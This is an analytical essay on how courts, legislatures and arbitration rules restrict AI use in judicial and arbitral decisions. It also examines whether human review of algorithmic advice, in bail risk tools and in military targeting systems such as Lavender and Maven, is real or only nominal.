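New York's court system set up a committee on AI in April 2024 and released its policy on 10 October 2025. Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025) reported that the policy took effect immediately. California's task force published a model policy in February 2025, and the rule and standard were in force by September, according to *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*, a presentation by the task force's chair, Hill (2025). By contrast, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty.

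Courts can move this fast partly because they write these rules for people they already supervise, so no legislature has to vote and nobody outside the judiciary can block the text. They can also borrow wording. The introduction to the High Court of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) repeats some of the English guidance almost word for word, and a California court could comply with Rule 10.430 by adopting the main parts of the model policy unchanged.

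Courts also risk little by acting early, because they can revise the rules later. England's October 2025 guidance replaced a six-month-old version. The press release *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) calls New York's policy a foundation for "ongoing adaptations". Gujarat's policy stays in force until the High Court revises it, although the Supreme Court of India or the legislature can override it.

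A rule that judges must keep deciding cases is also easier to adopt because it takes nothing away from them. The more ambitious Indian draft has had a slower start. It would create a national supervisory body with five committees, as well as an AI committee in every High Court. The Supreme Court opened the draft to public comment, then extended the deadline to 15 July 2026 after requests for more time.

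Courts that can revise their own rules can also easily weaken them. The English guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because "current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". If judges come to find the analysis convincing, that reason will no longer hold, and the judiciary could delete the advice without anyone else's approval. Better chatbots would give the Gujarat court less reason to abandon its ban, because it justified the ban by arguing that judging belongs to human conscience.

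### Restating existing duties

The New York State Bar Association's article says the state's AI rules largely reflect ethical duties that judges and lawyers already had, and that it is unclear how courts will enforce those duties. In *AI and the Judiciary*, the law firm Wiggin called much of the English guidance "self-explanatory".

The criticism is strongest for the sentences about who decides. New York bases its ban on delegation on two existing conduct rules, one about public confidence in judges and the other about handling cases promptly, efficiently and fairly. It lists the ban under "guiding principles" but states that its mandatory requirements are in a later section. That section covers approved products, training, confidential data and the review of AI output, but not who decides. The words "may not delegate" are still clear enough to use against a judge who let a chatbot pick the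 winner, but that judge would surely have been in trouble before 2025 too. California's standard likewise tells judges not to use AI to discriminate "unlawfully", which the law already forbade.

The rules add more on other subjects. New York's judges and court staff must now complete training before using generative AI. They may not upload court filings to a public chatbot, even if the filings are already public, because a court might later seal the case. These duties are specific, and a supervisor could check compliance. The criticism also applies much less to Gujarat's ban on AI drafts, even if a judge has reviewed them, or to Brazil's ban on predicting reoffending, because both forbid things a conscientious judge might otherwise do.

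Restating a duty can still help people who did not realise it applied to AI, such as a clerk who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine. But Wingate and Neals already had a duty to check what they signed, and their rulings went out with the errors anyway. A court would probably do more to prevent a repeat by adding a procedural check, for instance by keeping a ruling off the docket until a second person has checked its quotations against the sources.

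## Laws and rulings that bind judges and arbitrators from outside

Legislatures and reviewing courts set some rules on AI that judges and arbitrators must obey and cannot change, unlike the rules that courts write for themselves. The strictest recent ones apply to arbitrators, private decision-makers who settle disputes in place of a court. Courts normally enforce an arbitrator's decision, called an award, and there is usually no appeal. In 2026 California banned arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, and a Quebec judge annulled an award after finding that an arbitrator had done this.

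### California's ban on delegation

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) describes it as the first US state law aimed specifically at how lawyers and arbitrators use generative AI.

The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record (the evidence and arguments in the case) without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. For example, if neither side has given evidence about what roofers usually charge and an arbitrator asks a chatbot, she must tell the parties before using the answer to set damages.

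SB 574's section on arbitrators sets no penalty and does not require courts to annul an award if an arbitrator breaks the rule. Mayer Brown expects losing parties to be able to use the new law to challenge such awards. The law also allows complaints against arbitration providers certified by the State Bar, which regulates California's lawyers. But certification is voluntary, so most enforcement will probably depend on losing parties who suspect that AI made the decision.

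### How the duty on judges disappeared

Senator Thomas Umberg's bill originally applied only to lawyers and arbitrators. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for a January hearing, says he based it partly on Standard 10.80, the California courts' non-binding standard for judges. He also based it on a ruling that ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 for filing an appeal full of quotations invented by ChatGPT. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 on 29 January, according to LegiScan's *CA SB574* (2026).

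In June Umberg added a requirement that judges disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. Within days, legislators agreed to replace it with an instruction to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes both changes.

| Stage | Judges | Arbitrators |
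|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | No duty | May not delegate any part of a decision, or any task that could influence one; responsible for the whole award |
| 22 June | Must disclose reliance on generative AI in researching or drafting a ruling | The same |
| Amendments agreed by 1 July | No duty; the Judicial Council must revisit Standard 10.80 every two years | Much the same |
| Final law | No duty; the Judicial Council must revisit Standard 10.80, with no interval set | May not delegate any part of a decision; must disclose AI-generated information from outside the record |

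The final law therefore requires even less than the July compromise. The council must "publicly revisit, and revise as necessary" its standard, but the law sets no deadline, and a single review that changed nothing would probably satisfy it.

Umberg told the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 30 June that he wanted the bill to make the use of AI in courts "transparent", according to the Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026). The law requires lawyers to tell the court when they have used generative AI in a document they submit, but it does not require judges to tell lawyers when they have used it in a ruling.

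California judges are already using such tools. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk from the company Learned Hand, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that at least nine other states have similar pilots. If a Los Angeles judge relied on the AI clerk to draft a ruling, the June text would have required her to disclose that. Standard 10.80 recommends only that judges consider disclosing AI use, and only in content for the public.

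The committee's analysis does not explain why legislators dropped the duty. It lists one opponent of the bill, the American Arbitration Association, whose letter was about AI in arbitration. The Daily Journal reported that the Judicial Council had already adopted similar rules for judges. Legislators may have thought these rules made the duty unnecessary, in which case they overestimated the standard.

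The Judicial Council of California is not on the list of opponents, so there is no direct evidence that it had the duty removed. But a year earlier it had openly opposed a broader bill, Assembly Bill 1018, which would have regulated automated systems used to make "consequential decisions" about people. In its September 2025 *Senate Floor Alert*, the council urged senators to vote against AB 1018 unless the bill excluded "the judicial branch and its developers".

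The council said it shared the aim of stopping people from abdicating decisions to automated systems. Its objections were practical:

- Courts would lose risk assessment tools for pretrial release, so defendants would spend longer in jail.
- State law already requires judges to take account of a risk tool when they deal with sex offenders.
- Courts might have to withdraw an online service that lets low-income drivers reduce their traffic fines.
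- Compliance would cost $200 million to $300 million a year. Giving up the tools instead would create extra work costing $120 million to more than $200 million a year.

The cost estimates come from an interested party, and the alert does not break them down. The point about sex offenders is better, because it makes little sense for one law to require a tool that another law makes too expensive to use. But that supports exempting that tool or paying for compliance, not exempting every system a court might use.

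### Whether the AI arbitrator can survive

The American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator in September 2025. The service handles construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it. It works only from documents, and cases that depend on whether a witness is credible are not eligible. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 past decisions to predict how a human arbitrator would rule.

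The software reads each side's submissions, summarises them and invites the parties to comment on the summaries. It then evaluates the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and signs it. The association estimates that this would cut the time for a small case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to the Daily Journal's *AI in ADR*.

That article predicted that SB 574 would make the AI arbitrator "virtually unusable", but it was commenting on an earlier version of the bill. That version also banned arbitrators from delegating any task that could influence a decision and from letting AI replace their own analysis. The final law contains neither clause. Mayer Brown leaves open whether human review, party consent and a narrow type of case will satisfy lawmakers and courts that want humans to keep making the decision.

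There is a reasonable argument that the service is still lawful. A human arbitrator who studies the submissions, reaches a conclusion and then corrects the software's draft has arguably delegated only the writing. Legislators also removed the clause that most clearly covered the tool, after the association opposed the bill. However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described the bill's list of prohibitions as using "various synonyms for 'delegate'", so legislators may have thought that shortening the list changed nothing.

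The association could also argue that the parties chose the software, so the arbitrator did not delegate anything to it. But the law has no exception for cases where the parties consent.

The law's wording seems to favour the argument against the service. It covers "any part" of the decision-making process, and it is hard to argue that evaluating the merits of a claim falls outside that. The human arbitrator's review and signature would probably be enough if the law reserved only the final decision. But an arbitrator who starts from the software's evaluation has let it do part of the decision-making, even if she checks it carefully. On this reading, the association could still use AI in California to organise documents, but not to propose who should win.

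Federal law might help the association. The Federal Arbitration Act, which Congress passed in 1925 to promote arbitration, overrides state laws that interfere with arbitration agreements. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought that SB 574 probably does not conflict with the act, because the bill only sets guidelines for using AI and does not affect whether claims go to arbitration. That reasoning is less convincing for the AI arbitrator, because two companies that agree to use it have made that choice part of their arbitration agreement. They could argue that California is refusing to enforce that agreement.

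### The award that Quebec annulled

A Quebec judge arrived at a similar ban without any statute on AI in arbitration. Centre de Santé Osman, a Montreal care centre, claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health body it had contracts with. The centre had received no payment for 23 months, although several of its places were officially available. The health body finally refused to pay in November 2021. The contract allowed 90 days to send a formal notice of disagreement, but the centre's association did not send one until August 2024.

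The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. The centre and its association asked a court to annul the award. They argued that it relied on legal writings and cases that did not exist, which suggested that AI had drafted it.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026. Santé Québec had argued that Quebec law does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulling an award. Sheehan agreed, but said that a court can still annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure, and that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to make the decision.

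Sheehan also relied on the value of writing reasons, quoting an earlier judgment that decision-makers often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator who has someone else write the reasons misses the chance to find such mistakes. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, partly so that an award reflects only their own opinion. Sheehan concluded that arbitrators must write their own decisions. They may still use researchers, clerks, translation help and notes prepared by the parties' lawyers, as long as they remain responsible for the text.

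To decide whether a breach of procedure is serious enough to annul an award, a court has to consider whether the breach damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the result. In this case the invented authorities were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, according to Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (2026). Sheehan found that Jeanniot had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026).

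There was only indirect evidence that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to AI. The main sign that he had used AI was the false cases, which Practical Law describes as "likely" generated by it. If he had let a chatbot decide the case but replaced its false citations with real ones, the centre would probably have had nothing to take to court.

The dismissal itself may have been correct. Sheehan rejected the centre's other argument, that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, and noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice period. He also explained that a court can't annul an award just because the arbitrator misread the law. Misreading a real case is therefore not enough to annul an award, but relying on imaginary cases is, even if the result is defensible. This makes sense if the parties are entitled to a particular person's reasoning as well as an acceptable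 outcome.

Sheehan's argument about respecting the parties' choice would partly support the AI arbitrator, because its users have chosen to have software draft the award. But a person who edits a finished draft may never have to work out the justification, so his argument about writing reasons would count against it.

The law firm Borden Ladner Gervais reads the judgment's guidance on AI as extending to judicial decisions (*The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, 2026). Much of the reasoning does apply to judges, who must also justify their rulings and keep the public's confidence. But someone who suspects a judge of delegating a ruling has different remedies. According to ComplexDiscovery, a federal court in Nevada held that judicial immunity barred a lawsuit alleging that a state judge had delegated her ruling to AI. Judicial immunity does not prevent a ruling from being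 appealed.

### Virginia, France and the European Union

Some laws already bind judges directly. Virginia's House Bill 1642, passed in 2025, requires the judge or other responsible official to make each decision, from pretrial release and prosecution to sentencing and parole. A defendant can challenge the use of an AI tool's recommendation on any ground the law allows.

The Virginia law binds prosecutors and parole officials as well as judges, so it covers more people than Wisconsin's ruling on risk scores. But it does not require the written cautions that Wisconsin attaches to a score. A Virginia judge may read a risk score, agree with it and impose the sentence it suggests, as long as the judge makes the decision. Most judges would say they already decide for themselves, so the law probably changes little in the courtroom.

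France's rule is older and stricter. Since 1978 its data protection law has barred judges from basing decisions that assess a person's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate that person's personality. The current version does not require the processing to be the only basis for the decision, so a French judge who gave a personality-based risk score as one of several grounds for a prison sentence could break the rule. A Wisconsin judge may use a score as a supporting factor. The French rule covers only this kind of assessment, so it would not stop a judge from asking a chatbot whether a builder had breached a contract.

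Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers many more subjects, but it usually does not apply when a judge reads a machine's recommendation and signs the ruling, because the decision is then not "solely" automated. The regulation also excludes criminal cases, and national data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so courts face a much lower risk of fines under it than banks do.

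The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The same applies to similar systems for arbitration and other ways of settling disputes out of court. Software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, is not in this class.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Courts that use such a system must assign trained people to oversee it. Those people must be able to reject its output, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The act therefore covers the quality of human review, which the Virginia law and Article 22 largely leave unspecified.

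The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, so courts and developers do not yet have to meet them. The duties also may not apply when a judge consults an ordinary chatbot, because the classification depends on a system's intended purpose and the developer may never have designed or registered the chatbot for courts. In the act's preamble, EU legislators wrote that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself.

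### How far court rules have stalled

Some jurisdictions have already made binding rules for courts. France's ban is nearly half a century old, Virginia's law is in force, and California's starts to apply in January 2027. Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 574 unanimously, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk*. A Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because it found that a machine had done part of the arbitrator's work. None of the pledges about nuclear launch has comparable legal force.

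The claim is more accurate about outside limits on how judges use generative AI. California legislators considered a modest disclosure duty and then left the matter to the courts. The EU's duties are more demanding but have not taken effect. Virginia's law reserves the decision for humans without restricting the advice that comes before it. Of the laws that already bind judges, only France's restricts what may influence a decision, and only for one kind of assessment.

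Arbitrators in California now face a stricter rule than judges do, although judges have more power over people's lives, including the power to send them to prison. The difference is hard to justify by the stakes, but easier to defend because judges already work under a code of conduct and their rulings can be appealed, whereas courts rarely review the substance of an arbitrator's award. But an appeal is of limited use to someone who doesn't know that AI helped write the ruling. The June amendment would have required judges to disclose this.

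## When the human approval is only nominal

Brazil lets judges use AI drafts if they revise them, and Wisconsin lets judges consider risk scores as long as the judge decides the sentence. Both rules depend on the judge noticing when the machine is wrong. Approval is nominal when the person giving it has too little time, information or freedom to change the machine's result. Nominal approval satisfies many of the rules that reserve a decision for a human. Even a reviewer who does intervene can make the results worse.

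### When a review adds errors

Suppose a system gives the wrong result in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct results. The final error rate is the errors the reviewer missed plus the errors the reviewer introduced:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If a system is wrong in 10 per cent of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 20 per cent of the 100 errors leaves 80. If the reviewer also overrides 5 per cent of the 900 correct results, that adds 45 errors. The total is then 125 errors, or 12.5 per cent, so the review has made the results worse.

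Review improves accuracy only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The table shows how many of the system's errors a reviewer would have to catch to offset wrongly overriding 5 per cent of the correct results.

| System's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| 40% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 2% | Impossible |

A more accurate system is therefore harder to improve by review, because it leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct results that a reviewer could wrongly override. In the example, approving everything would leave the error rate at 10 per cent, which is lower than the rate after the reviewer's overrides. The number of overrides is also a poor measure of the quality of a review. The reviewer in the example is right in only 20 of 65 overrides, although overriding that many results might look diligent.

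The formula counts all errors equally, which is often inappropriate for weapons. If the 1,000 cases are people a system has proposed as targets, the reviewer reduces wrongful approvals from 100 to 80 but also rejects 45 lawful targets. An army that cares much more about wrongful deaths than missed targets should keep this reviewer, even though the total error rate has risen. A judge has no equally safe option, because wrongly jailing a defendant harms that person and wrongly releasing one may harm someone else.

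The number of errors a reviewer catches depends mostly on time, information, authority and incentives. A reviewer with a few seconds can catch only obvious errors. More time helps little if the reviewer sees only the machine's output. The officers who doubted the false missile warnings of 1980 could compare the display with sensor data. Wisconsin judges, by contrast, receive written cautions that a risk score may be wrong, but the cautions don't identify which scores are. A reviewer also needs the authority to reject a result without asking permission. If a superior questions every rejection and nobody investigates the approvals, most officers will learn to approve.

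### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. On 3 April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of it. According to Fortune (2024), they reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and was about 90 per cent accurate.

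According to the investigation, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Longreads (2024) reproduces this passage.

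If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking only a target's sex would catch any women among them but miss nearly all the men, so it might catch almost none of the errors.

The lack of time would also have been largely a choice. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. Forty officers could spend ten minutes on each name and finish in about four weeks. Ten minutes may still be too short to examine raw intelligence properly, but it is 30 times as long as the reported check. In earlier Israeli operations, staff discussed whether a person was a legitimate target and a legal adviser then signed off on the decision, according to a Guardian report copied in the AI Incident Database.

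The Israeli military denied the central claim the same day, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who might be one (The Washington Times, 2024). It described its information systems as tools for analysts. In a reply to The Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives "eligible to attack".

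Part of this reply is compatible with the allegation, since officers under pressure may use a database as a list of targets even if it was not intended as one. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant. The investigation relied on six unnamed intelligence sources, according to The Conversation, and the military's answer relied on its own statements.

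Later evidence has weakened the claim about seconds per target but hasn't settled it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe Lavender as a system that Israel used to generate targeting recommendations, which supports the investigation on that point. But they think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They make this point in a footnote, where they don't examine the evidence. Horowitz also ran the Pentagon office that updated the American directive on autonomous weapons, so he knows the field well but is not a detached observer.

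If their explanation is right, the problem would lie more with the rules than with careless officers. A commander who accepts names at 90 per cent confidence has accepted that one in ten may be wrong. An officer who approves such a name has obeyed orders, so training officers to be more sceptical would change little. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that any hurried review probably had several causes, including automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets. It adds that analysts would need to understand how the software worked even if, as Israel says, it only managed intelligence.

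### Faster targeting in Iran and Ukraine

The United States has used AI on a large scale to help choose targets in its 2026 war against Iran. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, who cite a Bloomberg report from March, the US command for the region used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. They call such software key to American forces' ability to attack thousands of targets in a short time.

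Before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting staff of 20. Kahn and colleagues report that the unit performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 people. Much of the eliminated work may have been copying data between systems, which doesn't need to be reserved for humans. But if 20 people approve as many targets as 2,000 people used to prepare, far fewer people have looked at the evidence for each target. The paper doesn't report how often commanders rejected Maven's suggestions, so we can't tell from the smaller staff whether the remaining review was real or nominal.

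Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems combine battlefield sensor data and recommend actions. In 2025 the defence ministry announced that its forces had deployed Delta at every level of command. These systems and Maven are decision-support tools, so an army can adopt them and still claim that a person makes every decision to attack.

### Who follows wrong advice

Real accidents have involved both kinds of failure in the error model. In 2003, faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame an established practice of relying on the automated settings. But in 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected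 the identification and shot it down.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such systems in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten harder ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the source as thoroughly tested, and whether the advice was correct.

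Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

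A changed answer may have been a correction, since about half of the advice was correct. Participants also had good reason to want help, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds and guessing would have given them 2.5. Deferring to an algorithm shows little bias when a person can barely identify the aircraft.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. This time the researchers separated good changes of answer from bad ones, using only the easier rounds, in which a participant could work out the right answer from the picture. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. The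 estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

The cadets seemed no better than the public at accepting correct advice. The researchers recorded rejection of correct advice, which they called "algorithm aversion", in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's. These figures are probably too high. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 rounds with advice, and the paper's total is 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice only confirmed the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it was counted as rejecting the advice.

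The result for wrong advice is encouraging, but it comes from students looking at pictures for a little course credit. A targeting officer may be exhausted and under orders to find more targets. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, which probably kept participants alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more errors of this kind when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This makes the error model more pessimistic, because as a system improves, its reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of its errors even though they need to catch a larger share to help.

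### Judges often disagree with the score

The evidence on judges is better because researchers can compare rulings with what defendants did after release. It suggests that judges do not approve whatever the machine recommends.

The first randomised trial of a risk tool in real court decisions began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or to require cash bail. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

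Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the experiment's first year. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the scores and in 705 of the 948 cases with them.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, including recommendations the judge never saw.

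| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with 75.5 per cent of the machine's recommendations after seeing them, but would have agreed with most of them anyway. Seeing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. A court that published only the 75.5 per cent figure would therefore give the impression that the machine influenced its judge more than it did. When the judge rejected a recommendation, it was usually to be more lenient.

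Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions in this county more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, particularly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released on a signature bond. A large language model deciding alone would also have done worse than the judge.

One limitation of the trial is that the judge saw the assessment in only half of the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges as responding more to a tool the more often they see it. If judges behave this way, using the assessment in every case might have a larger effect than it had in the trial.

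Evidence from Kentucky suggests that a recommendation can influence judges more than a score does. Judges there already saw risk scores before June 2011. From then on, they also received an explicit recommendation to be lenient, but only for defendants who scored below a fixed cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023, *Algorithmic Help*). In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared defendants near the cut-off and found that the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent.

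Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the official tool recommended it. This incentive can affect even a judge who does not trust the tool at all. Some judges may already have wanted to be lenient and needed only the protection. For others, the recommendation may have replaced their own judgment, and the release figures look the same in both cases.

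In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) found that Kentucky's 2011 bail reform increased releases only slightly, and that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar decline in Virginia, which introduced a risk tool in 2003 to help keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that judges often overrode the tool and that its influence decreased over time. It also reports that judges tended to be more lenient than the tool advised towards some groups, defined by traits such as age or employment, but gave black defendants longer sentences than it implied.

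Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. The estimate assumes that the people judges imprisoned would have behaved like released people with the same score. That may be too optimistic, since judges might have imprisoned some people because of a danger the score did not capture. Still, the pattern of overrides shows that Virginia's judges were exercising their own judgment long before the state's 2025 law required them to make the decision.

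### Overriding well and overriding badly

A judge who often overrides an algorithm is doing more than approving its recommendations, but the overrides may not improve the results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a US city where judges could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

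Random overrides can nearly double a system's error rate. If a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a reviewer reverses a random 10 per cent of its results, the reviewer will correct 10 per cent of its errors but spoil 10 per cent of its correct results. The final error rate is 18 per cent.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm did not have. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of whether someone will cause trouble before trial. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people, and their habits may not work elsewhere.

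In this city, the algorithm was usually better than the judges who overrode it, while in Dane County the judge was better than the tool. The tools, courts and methods all differed, so neither study can settle whether people or machines should make the final decision in general. A court that wants to know whether human review helps would have to measure its effect with its own judges and tool.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not show that judges rely on them too much. Working conditions may partly explain the contrast with the allegations about Lavender. The Dane County judge had a police officer's sworn account of every arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's work, family or record. The judge was also free to ignore the tool. A targeting officer who has only a name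 and 20 seconds to decide has almost none of this information or freedom.

But the Dane County judge had information, authority and a manageable number of cases, and the assessment still did not improve the judge's decisions. Even a conscientious reviewer with good working conditions can be unable to tell when a machine's advice is wrong.

### Judges and language models

The evidence on risk scores may not apply to language models. Most of the tools in these studies are simple formulas that use a handful of facts and give the judge a number or a one-line recommendation. A language model can produce several pages of argument and a draft ruling. A judge who disagrees with the draft has to write a replacement, which is more work than rejecting a score.

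Recent research has mostly tested the models themselves, not how judges use them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) puts 20 model configurations in the role of judge and gives each the same arguments from AI advocates, to measure how easily each is persuaded. This measurement is useful to courts because a party with a better advocate should not win a weak case just by wording it to suit the software.

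*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tests whether models are biased by irrelevant facts, such as the prestige of a person or organisation. The models did modestly better than people in some respects, but they were more inclined than people to see a victim as morally good because of what had happened to them. Results also varied between models and between repeated runs, and some models occasionally refused to answer. The paper concludes that these problems limit the models' immediate use in helping judges.

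Different models may also make the same mistakes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) finds that people disagree about legal questions much more than models do, even when the models come from different families. That consistency could make rulings more uniform, which would be good for litigants whose cases now depend on which judge they get. But it also makes a second chatbot a weak check on the first, since both may give the same wrong answer. A human reviewer is more likely to disagree, though some of the disagreement will be noise.

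A judge's signature on a ruling is therefore even weaker evidence of review than it was before. The two faulty federal orders of 2025 were issued after staff had used AI and without the usual review in chambers. Studies of bail scores could not have predicted this, because they begin at the point when a judge looks at the machine's advice.

### Whether oversight rules make bad tools acceptable

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they depend on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that people generally do this badly.

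Green also argues that if officials believe a person will catch the errors, they may approve a tool they would otherwise have rejected as too inaccurate or too secret. The rule then gives the tool legitimacy and protects it from criticism without making it safer. The rule also lets the agency that bought the tool and the company that built it blame failures on the judge or officer who approved the result.

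The Wisconsin ruling illustrates the first effect. The justices accepted a secret formula partly because judges were free to disagree with its scores, but that freedom does little to make up for the secrecy if judges cannot tell which scores are wrong.

Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and reject the proposal. Under this approach, requiring human approval would not be enough to justify using an unsuitable algorithm.

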